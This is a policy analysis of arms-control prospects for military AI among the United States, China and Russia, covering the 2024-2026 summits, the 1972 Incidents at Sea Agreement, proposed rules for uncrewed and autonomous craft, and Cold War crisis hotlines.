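# Which AI topics the United States, China and Russia can negotiate

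## Three rivals and the kinds of agreement open to them

The United States, China and Russia are the world's three largest nuclear powers, and each plans for a possible war with at least one of the others. All three are building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, and American and Chinese companies make the most capable models. Since 2024 the three countries' leaders have raised AI with one another at summits, while their diplomats discuss military AI at the United Nations (UN). The talks have produced some promises and a plan for a US-China safety channel, but no treaty. Whether the governments can go further depends a good deal on which questions they choose to negotiate.

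### Why rivals agree at all

Rivalry does not rule out agreement. On 8 May 1972 President Richard Nixon announced the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet supply ships were using. Eighteen days later, in Moscow, he signed two arms control agreements with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Both men wanted to win the Cold War, but they shared a narrow interest in avoiding a nuclear exchange. Each needed the other's help to avoid one, because the United States, however careful, could not prevent a war that began with a Soviet mistake.

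Much the same mixture exists in 2026. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, Chinese President Xi Jinping warned that mishandling Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, would lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Trump said afterwards that the last thing Americans wanted was a war 9,500 miles away. Both remarks appear in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Neither president gave up anything on Taiwan, but both described a war over it as something to avoid.

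A topic is tractable if the governments concerned could realistically reach an agreement on it and keep it while remaining rivals. Tractability is separate from importance. Researchers at Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, note that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Promising never to build such an algorithm is easy partly because hardly anyone wants to build it. The researchers think the military consequences of AI come mostly from how armed forces fit it into training, doctrine and routine. An agreement on how staff officers use AI in a crisis might therefore prevent more harm, but it would be much harder to write.

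### Terms that diplomats use

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to fear that another will. Missile submarines that would survive a surprise attack, for example, contribute to it because they could retaliate. Inadvertent escalation happens when an accident, a malfunction or a misreading makes a conflict grow without either side intending it. For example, a naval drone might lose its steering and ram a destroyer, and the captain might take this for an attack and open fire. Much of the worry about military AI concerns inadvertent escalation, because software that acts within seconds leaves officers little time to discover a mistake.

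A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notice, a hotline or a rule of conduct, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Arms control goes further and limits the number, type or use of weapons. The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Such limits require verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. A launch notice is much easier to verify, because the other side's satellites and radars can detect an unannounced launch.

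A political commitment is a public promise between governments that, unlike New START, is not legally binding. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin made one in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no date for it. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would force the countries to comply, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Leaders can make such promises quickly, without a vote in the US Senate, and drop them just as quickly.

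Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks include only officials, as when American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Track 1.5 talks bring officials and outside experts together, as the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing does for defence ministries and scholars. Track 2 talks include only outside experts, such as the scientists who have discussed nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences since 1957.

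### What remains of nuclear arms control

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may deploy. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend the treaty largely to the war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was still large enough as China's grew. The Russian government had proposed a one-year extension, but Trump did not respond, according to IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026).

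The wider nuclear arms control system is also in poor shape. Most countries have renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, whose members review it roughly every five years. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces. Its government argues, correctly, that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025, while the United States and Russia had more than 5,000 each. American officials point instead to how fast China's arsenal is growing. Because the two sides use different measures, neither's figures settle the dispute, which has blocked the three-way reductions that Trump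 has sought since his first term.

Trump has kept trying to start arms control talks with China and Russia. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, reports that Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" in Beijing and received a very positive response, while the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. In April a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats told Davenport's magazine that they could not confirm that a written proposal existed. The three leaders announced no arms control talks in Shenzhen. The American analyst Jennifer Kavanagh had already told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that she doubted three-way talks would come within two years (Черненко, 2026,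 *«Все, что снижает порог применения ядерного оружия, опасно»*).

Researchers at Perry World House see AI as a possible way around this blockage, because concern about the technology has created some momentum for cooperation that nuclear diplomacy lacks. They argue that diplomats can write rules for AI even though it changes fast, because armed forces absorb it slowly, and that is the speed that matters. That seems right for nuclear forces, whose commanders replace equipment cautiously. The argument is weaker for commercial models, which companies release to the public without waiting for any military to adopt them.

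### The leaders' meetings

AI has reached the leaders mainly through meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. Five summits touched on it:

- Lima, November 2024: President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Busan, October 2025: Trump and Xi dealt mostly with trade, and the Chinese account listed AI among possible fields of cooperation.
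- Beijing, May 2026: Trump and Xi made little progress on AI, in the judgement of analysts on the page CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026).
- Washington, September 2026: the two agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and to use the term "super intelligence" for the technology, according to the White House.
- Shenzhen, November 2026: Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

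The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) also covers the Shenzhen meeting. The Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reported in *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026) that Putin said the three had discussed the opportunities and threats of AI. The leaders' declaration covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risks, but does not mention AI.

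The main diplomatic result of the Beijing summit was Trump and Xi's agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Davenport takes the phrase to be as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. CSIS interprets it as a Chinese attempt to prolong the truce in the trade war and hold off new tariffs and export controls. Yet within a week Xi was using "strategic stability" in its older, nuclear sense. He and Putin condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, as a threat to it, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026).

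Both governments also attached conditions. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that the White House added the words "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", while the Chinese statement called for respect for each side's "core interests". Harding thinks Chinese officials could call American arms sales to Taiwan a breach of the understanding. The Chinese government already cited such sales when it broke off talks with the United States on nuclear risks in July 2024. Any AI talks between the two countries could end the same way.

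### What each government wants, and what it refuses

The Trump administration's first aim is American dominance in AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for countering Chinese influence in international rule-making bodies. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump took the same line in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but Reuters reported that on the same day he said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The two statements are largely compatible, because the administration will discuss particular dangers with China, leader to leader, but refuses a global regulator and any rule that it thinks would hold American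 companies back.

The Chinese government prefers a larger forum. In its own action plan on global AI governance, also from July 2025, it gave the UN the central role and asked for wider access to the technology for developing countries. On weapons, its envoy told a UN conference in 2021 that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", as reported in South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The United States was then the country best placed to seek such superiority, so the principle would have done little to restrict China. But Xi does not insist on the UN for everything. In Shenzhen he asked for direct coordination with the United States on AI security risks and said the technology should stay under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

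In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government said that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals have a duty to disarm first. It would presumably object on the same grounds to a limit that preserved an American lead in AI. It also wants relief from American export controls, which the US government regards as a matter of national security.

Russia's companies make none of the leading models, but its diplomats have set out its position on military AI in more detail than the other two governments have in these talks. In a June 2026 paper, Russia accepts multilateral talks on the subject if governments alone make the decisions, by consensus (Russian Federation, 2026). It names two suitable forums. One is the UN Disarmament Commission, to which every UN member belongs. The other is the group of government experts in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons, which select and attack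 targets without further human action once activated. Russia is willing to discuss definitions, the application of existing law, AI systems that directly support combat, and confidence-building measures, provided that any exchange of information is voluntary.

Russia calls talks on bans or restrictions premature until states agree on basic terms, and it opposes "arbitrary" international oversight and "discriminatory" export controls. It describes the international summits on "responsible" military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, as destructive. It argues that nobody has settled who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and that the standards would protect the lead of the countries that wrote them while holding back "undesirable" ones. This argument is convenient for a country at war that wants to use new weapons without restrictions, but the question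 of who decides is legitimate, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to ask it.

Russia's position is most easily mistaken for agreement when the topic is human control. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the Russian Federation called human control an important constraint and placed responsibility on the official who orders a weapon's use. It also said that each state should choose its own methods of control, which need not be direct and could include testing or limits on targets, area or duration. The submission provides for intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system", which could allow one machine to supervise another. The 2026 paper lists greater reliability among the methods of control but rejects reliability as a concept for international discussion. Russian diplomats apparently accept that their armed forces practise it but object to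 foreigners asking about it. *No New Rules Needed*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, attributes this outlook to the conviction that the existing law of war is sufficient.

Putin sounds more open. In October 2026 he told the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual conference in Russia, that people should work out rules for using AI now and that a human should always make the final decision (Ильина, 2026, *Путин ответил на вопрос, использует ли он ИИ*). He was speaking of AI in general, and the June paper contains no new rules for weapons. Putin also worries about dependence on foreign technology, and in November he called for "sovereign" Russian models (Герцен, 2026, *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ*). Yet after he met Xi in May, Russian officials said they hoped to run their flagship model on Chinese chips, according to the Asia Society. The two governments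 had already said they needed to cooperate more on military AI, in a joint statement published by Interfax (2025). An American negotiator therefore cannot treat Russia and China as unconnected, or assume that a promise from one covers the other.

The three governments disagree about where to negotiate, even before they discuss the rules themselves. American officials favour direct talks with China, Chinese officials use both direct talks and the UN, and Russian officials want UN bodies that decide by consensus, which gives every participant a veto. States held their first informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes these exchanges as a possible start for a permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to write norms together.

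### Four questions for each case

The prospects differ a great deal from one AI topic to another, and four questions bring out most of the difference.

1. What do the sides both fear? If only one government fears a danger, the other can demand payment for helping to reduce it, or simply exploit it.
2. What would each give up? Advance notice of a missile launch costs almost nothing, whereas a limit on advanced AI might cost a country its lead.
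3. Can each side see the other cheat? A captain can watch how a rival's warship behaves, but nobody can photograph a model running on a server from orbit.
4. Who must take part? Two navies can settle how their own ships behave. An agreement to keep a dangerous capability from spreading may fail if one capable government or company stays outside it.

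## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and rules for uncrewed vessels and aircraft

Warships of rival navies often sail close together in peacetime because each side wants to watch the other. American and Soviet crews did this dangerously for much of the 1960s. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* recounts that Admiral Sergei Gorshkov was building up the Soviet fleet after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the Vietnam War helped bring the two navies into the same waters. Pilots flew low over ships and practised attacks on them. Captains "shouldered" rival ships, bumping them on purpose to push them off course.

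On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) reports that American accounts named the wrong Soviet ship for decades. The Walker had been trying to keep Soviet ships from disrupting flights from the aircraft carrier Hornet, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). A year later a Soviet bomber made several close passes of another American carrier, the Essex, and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

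### The 1972 agreement

The US government proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet government accepted only in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) links the acceptance to a 1970 collision between a Soviet destroyer and the British carrier Ark Royal. Soviet leaders were apparently afraid that their own young and inexperienced officers might set off a confrontation between the superpowers, according to a book review published by Air University, the US Air Force's college.

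Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Their main disagreement was that the Soviet side wanted to fix how close ships and aircraft could come to one another, while the US Navy wanted only general rules of good conduct. With Nixon's visit to Moscow days away, the Soviet negotiators dropped this demand in return for a promise to revisit it. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, a day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed their arms control agreements.

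The agreement requires ships to obey the international collision regulations, which apply to all vessels, and adds rules for warships that meet on the high seas. Ships must stay well clear of one another. A ship that is shadowing another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not hinder or endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them, or shine lights on their bridges. They must not obstruct a carrier launching or landing aircraft, or ships taking on supplies at sea. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

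Much of the agreement concerns signals. According to Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, captains must show their intentions with internationally recognised signals, warn others when submarines are exercising nearby, and signal before they launch or land aircraft. Each side also broadcasts a warning, normally three to five days ahead, of any activity that could endanger shipping or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, the two navies exchange information through the naval attachés at their embassies in Washington and Moscow.

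Delegations from the two navies also meet every year to review the agreement. Winkler (2016) writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973 and that the countries take turns as host. That month the two governments added a protocol that protects non-military ships from simulated attacks. A joint committee was to study fixed distances, but the two sides never agreed on any.

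### How well it worked, and why

The number of incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, without a serious incident between them. This is probably the best evidence that the agreement worked, because the two navies had strong reasons to obstruct each other.

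Incidents continued, and Bogart (2018), reviewing a history of the subject, reports more than 300 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 within eight years, so either the rate kept falling or the two figures count different things. In 1988 Soviet ships shouldered two American warships in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The two governments disagreed about the right of passage there, and an agreement about the high seas did not settle the matter. More recent cases are harder to excuse. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the American destroyer Porter in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. Even so, officers from both countries met in Rhode Island that July to review the agreement and discuss violations.

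It is uncertain how much of the early improvement the agreement caused, because relations between the two governments were also getting better. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, list this détente among three conditions that made the agreement possible, along with fear that an incident could escalate and the fact that both navies had come to carry out similar surveillance. Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. *Beyond Competition* concludes from American records that each government wanted to reduce incidents in whatever way suited its other aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing it. That description is fair but hardly a criticism, because the negotiators had set out to stop ships from colliding while the rivalry continued.

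The agreement worked partly because it governed conduct and did not limit the size of either fleet. The Soviet navy had 25 cruisers to the US Navy's nine and far more submarines, but the US Navy had superior aircraft carriers. Any limit on numbers would have required the two sides to decide how many submarines were worth one carrier. The 1972 rules did not require either side to give up ships or stop spying on the other.

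The agreement also avoided political disputes. It took no position on Vietnam or the Middle East, and complaints went from one navy to the other instead of to foreign ministers. Naval officers attended the annual reviews. They understood the danger of a destroyer cutting across their bows, and their own crews ran the same risk. The Soviet navy had a further motive. Pedrozo points out that the agreement raised its standing at home by giving it a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Soviet army did not have. Other navies evidently found the model useful too, since twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

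### The US-China versions

American and Chinese officials have produced three sets of rules with a similar purpose:

- The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up regular meetings on safety at sea.
- The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014, gives ships common signals and manners for chance meetings. It is not legally binding, and China, Russia and the United States have all joined it.
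- Memoranda between the two defence ministries, also from 2014, include rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. A 2015 supplement covers aircraft that meet in flight.

According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the American delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the 1998 agreement's title because the phrase suggested a cold war. The 1998 text was also vaguer than its model and lacked detailed rules of the road.

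It did little to prevent trouble. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and Chinese authorities held the American crew for eleven days after an emergency landing. In March 2009 two cargo ships directed by three Chinese government vessels tried to snag the underwater listening cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped directly in front of the ship. The National Interest's *MOUs* recounts that in August 2014 a Chinese fighter passed within 50 to 100 feet of an American patrol aircraft. The memoranda followed that autumn, but Chinese warships continued to make dangerous approaches.

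Vague wording explains only a small part of this record. Redden and Saunders argue that the existing rules were good enough and that Chinese crews chose when to obey them. The dispute is about what foreign navies may do in a country's exclusive economic zone, which usually extends 200 nautical miles from its coast and gives it special rights over fish, oil and other resources. Most governments hold that foreign navies may operate there freely. The Chinese government regards American surveillance in its zone as hostile and illegal, and its ships and aircraft harass the Americans to make such missions riskier and more expensive. The American and Soviet navies both wanted fewer dangerous encounters, but the danger off the Chinese coast has been useful to China.

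Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, objected to a full Incidents at Sea Agreement with China for this reason and several others. From 2005 to 2009, most of the harassment came from maritime enforcement agencies and civilian boats, which an agreement between navies would not have covered. He also argued that a treaty would give the Chinese navy a status it had not earned, since it then had no aircraft carriers, though it now has three. Redden and Saunders thought Chinese attitudes might soften over ten to fifteen years as the navy grew and sailed farther from home, and most of that time has passed. Chinese officers now have more reason to want safe passage off other countries' coasts, but the old incentive remains in their own near seas.

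### When nobody is aboard

On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. One dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone. A fighter then struck the drone, which came down in the sea. The Russian defence ministry denied any contact. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, writes that the manoeuvres would have broken the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as manned military craft, so it does not cover drones.

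Shugart, a former submarine officer, finds similar gaps in the newer rules. Several of these rules depend on the legal definition of a warship, which requires an officer in command and a crew under military discipline.

| Existing rule | Problem when a craft is uncrewed |
|---|---|
| The 1972 agreement restricts dangerous flying near the other side's aircraft | It covers only aircraft with people aboard |
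| The 2014 US-China memorandum sets rules for meetings between warships | Its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed ships |
| The memorandum tells crews not to shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at personnel | It gives no guidance on blinding sensors or jamming a control link |
| The memorandum forbids either side to board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent | An uncrewed vessel may not count as one |
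| The 2014 multinational code provides radio calls and signals | It offers no way to communicate with an uncrewed craft |
| The collision regulations require a lookout at all times | An empty vessel cannot post one |

Better definitions might not have prevented the Reaper collision. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), expresses doubt that a confidence-building measure would have done so, because such measures help states avoid accidents and cannot stop deliberate interference. But the two governments disagreed about what had happened, and the 1972 agreement has a procedure for such disputes. If it had covered drones, American officers could have presented their evidence of an alleged violation at the next review.

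### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

Drones that a person steers by radio pose an easier problem than drones whose software makes some of the decisions. If a partly autonomous drone turns towards a ship, the captain cannot tell whether an officer ordered the turn, the software initiated it or the steering failed. The drone's commanders may not know either, and if they have lost contact they cannot call it back.

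In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement for such encounters. They used the 1972 agreement and maritime prize law as models. Prize law governed how European warships and privateers treated other ships in wartime, in centuries when a captain might be out of touch with home for months. It covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves and what happened to cargo and crew. A drone with no radio link is similarly cut off, but unlike a captain, it cannot use judgement when the rules do not fit the situation.

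The proposal centres on rules of the road for uncrewed craft. Governments would need to write these rules down, whether or not they were legally binding, so that everyone had the same expectations. Horowitz and Scharre would like them to be self-enforcing, so that breaking a rule hurts the state that breaks it. The law of war already has such rules. For example, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

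A second clause would have states share information about where they plan to deploy autonomous systems in disputed areas. A third would let the two militaries consult, possibly over a hotline, when one had questions about a system's behaviour. The military crisis-communications memorandum of September 2026 also covers such contacts.

Horowitz and Scharre add several companion measures, some of them weaker. States could mark their craft with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. But a navy could easily lie about this, and a drone may switch between modes during a voyage. An observer who trusted a signal and misunderstood it might be worse off than one who had no signal. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. This would help most in areas that several countries claim, but a government that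 withdrew its drones might seem to be giving up its claim.

The last measure is a "shoot-second" posture, under which armed drones would fire only if fired on first. A government could announce this posture without a treaty, and if every government did so, no drone would fire the first shot.

The other side can check compliance with only some clauses. A passing ship's crew can observe a drone's course, speed, lights and broadcasts, but not its software. The 2024 CNAS report therefore advises negotiators to stick to observable conduct. It lists several matters that a rival cannot readily verify, including whether a craft is under remote control and what its emergency instructions are. The report also prefers rules of conduct to a ban on autonomous weapons. It considers a ban unrealistic for ships and aircraft because autonomous and remotely piloted weapons differ mostly in their software.

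Before the First World War, prize law required a warship to stop a merchant vessel and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this became an easy target, so submarine commanders stopped complying. Rules for drones will likewise last only if the drones can do their jobs while obeying them.

The idea has supporters. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called in 2020 for US-China confidence-building measures that would extend to military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, argued that governments should agree on a procedure before the first serious accident, while the technology was still developing. But in March 2026 *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still described the agreement as something that states could adopt, perhaps by building on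 the US-China maritime talks.

### Testing the rules in a simulated crisis

CNAS and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University tested a more detailed version in 2023. Shugart drafted possible measures, ranging from a statement that the United States could make alone to a broad agreement with China. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, then designed a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the work, says the participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomatic experts, academics and staff from AI companies.

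In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. The organisers divided the participants into groups, gave each group a different set of rules to assume had been in place before the crisis, and asked how events might unfold.

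The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. Shugart gave three reasons in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. First, the US military would probably program its craft to follow the rules anyway, so it would give up little. Second, a public declaration would frame the debate on American terms and put some pressure on China. Third, predictable American drones would remove one of the two sources of confusion, so there would be fewer accidents even if China's drones stayed unpredictable.

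The exercise also showed that one or both sides might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis, because uncrewed craft let them show resolve without risking lives. CNAS calls using them this way a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step short of putting people in danger.

CNAS recommended three steps. First, the United States would declare that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed craft, ideally together with partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then seek small amendments through the existing US-China maritime talks. Later, the two countries could negotiate radio frequencies for contact with uncrewed craft, a promise not to blind their sensors, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard them. Shugart would add a way to announce that a drone has "gone rogue", meaning that its operators have lost control of it. Either side could suspend any of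 these measures except the nuclear ban at any time. That makes them easier to accept, but they might not be in force when the two navies most need them.

A one-day exercise is weak evidence for a policy. Founders Pledge's participant list mentions no Chinese officials, so participants presumably guessed what China would do. One participant said the group had probably spent more hours on rules for uncrewed systems that day than anyone had before. The finding therefore depends mostly on Shugart's reasons, which can be tested separately.

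### Cheap targets and useful ambiguity

The comparison with careful driving works less well if the other driver wants to hit you than if he is merely reckless. Uncrewed craft are tempting targets because nobody dies when one is lost. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and kept it for five days. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people over an unmanned aircraft would have been disproportionate. A rival who knows that American drones are programmed to give way may find them even easier to harass.

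A shoot-second posture, in which a drone fires only after being fired on, would not help much, because a crew can seize a drone with a net and a tow rope without firing. The US Navy could program its drones to shoot at anyone who rammed or seized them, but a drone might then kill sailors after an accidental collision, the kind of escalation the rules are meant to prevent.

This objection reduces the value of acting alone but does not eliminate it. If Shugart is right about how the US military would program its drones anyway, announcing it makes them only slightly more vulnerable. Shugart suggests that losing a drone may even ease tensions, because a government can retaliate against a machine and then stop. The rules mainly need to protect the people nearby, such as the crew of a destroyer who must decide within seconds whether an approaching drone is attacking. They are safer if American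 drones keep their distance, whatever happens to the drones.

The other objection is that governments may not want to be predictable. Shugart believes Chinese officers are trying to discourage American patrols by making them feel dangerous. If that works, publishing rules for Chinese drones would weaken the effect. The US military also has reason to keep its drones' responses secret. CNAS notes that a rival may provoke a drone to learn how its software or operators respond, and detailed rules would reveal some of this.

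Secrecy matters much more for some rules than for others. A navy loses little by publishing its drones' rules for passing other ships, because anyone with a radar can work out how a drone steers. The conditions under which an armed drone will shoot are far more sensitive, and a rival could not verify a promise about them. The case for adopting rules without China is therefore good for steering, lights, radio contact and warnings about lost drones, but weak for labels that show how autonomous a craft is and for detailed rules on the use of force.

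Uncrewed craft may also give negotiators a reason to reopen the 1972 argument over fixed distances. An experienced captain knows what "well clear" means in a given sea, but a programmer would find a number easier to work with. Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2016 and 2017, and radar and satellite navigation have made distances much easier to measure than they were when Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement. The US Navy has opposed fixed distances for crewed ships since the original talks. It could keep that position and still accept a minimum distance for uncrewed craft, which would answer part of an old Russian complaint and create a rule that both sides could check.

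## Crisis hotlines and the US-China channel for AI incidents

Good rules for ships and drones will not prevent every accident, and afterward each government needs to learn quickly what the other intended. American and Soviet leaders had no fast way to do this during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Nikita Khrushchev's long letter suggesting a settlement took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington from the US embassy in Moscow. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. Khrushchev finally had his acceptance read out on Radio Moscow because that was quicker.

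### The Washington-Moscow links

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Direct Communications Link, which opened that August. It was a teleprinter line, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave translators time to find the right words and leaders time to think. The operators sent test messages every hour to find any faults before a crisis.

The link first mattered in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American surveillance ship, the Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft from a carrier to help it. Soviet officers could see American warplanes heading towards the fighting. Johnson used the link to explain where the aircraft were going and why, and Kosygin passed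 the message to the Egyptian president. Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Both explanations and threats sent over a hotline can be useful to the government that receives them.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on accidental nuclear war, which listed events that each side must report to the other. An agreement in September 1987 created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to handle routine notices. One of the main American advocates of the centers was Senator John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. The agreement to give notice of missile launches followed in 1988.

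| Arrangement | What triggers a message | Who receives it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, in the judgement of the leader who sends the message | The other head of government | Staff must deliver the message promptly, but the leader need not reply |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | An accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems; interference with those systems | The other government, by hotline if the matter is urgent | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it |
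| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Events that arms control agreements list, plus voluntary "goodwill" notices | Duty staff at the US State Department or the Russian defence ministry | Staff pass the notice to the responsible officials |
| Launch notices, 1988 | A planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine | The other side's risk reduction centre | The sender gives the date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead |

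The duties in the 1971 agreement apply only if an incident "could create a risk" of nuclear war, and the government that has the incident decides whether it could. On 9 November 1979 a training program running on American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes. Leonid Brezhnev later complained to President Jimmy Carter that such errors must not happen. Carter's officials had seen no need to warn anyone because they knew no attack was under way, but Soviet commanders might have noticed American forces going on alert and concluded that the United States was preparing to attack.

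The Soviet government did better in October 1986, when a missile tube exploded aboard one of its nuclear-armed submarines off Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Ronald Reagan within about a day, and the Soviet government said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Gorbachev had his own reason to be prompt, because he had faced heavy criticism for his government's silence after the Chernobyl reactor accident that spring.

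Launch notices leave much less to judgement because a planned launch is a plain fact, and the centres' staff send and receive them routinely. New START alone produced more than 25,000 notices of various kinds. When Russia suspended that treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending the launch notices that the 1988 agreement requires. In November 2024 the Russian army fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russian officials warned the United States through the risk reduction centres about thirty minutes ahead, even though the 1988 agreement covers only long-range missiles and Russia classed the Oreshnik as medium-range. The warning made American officers less likely to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

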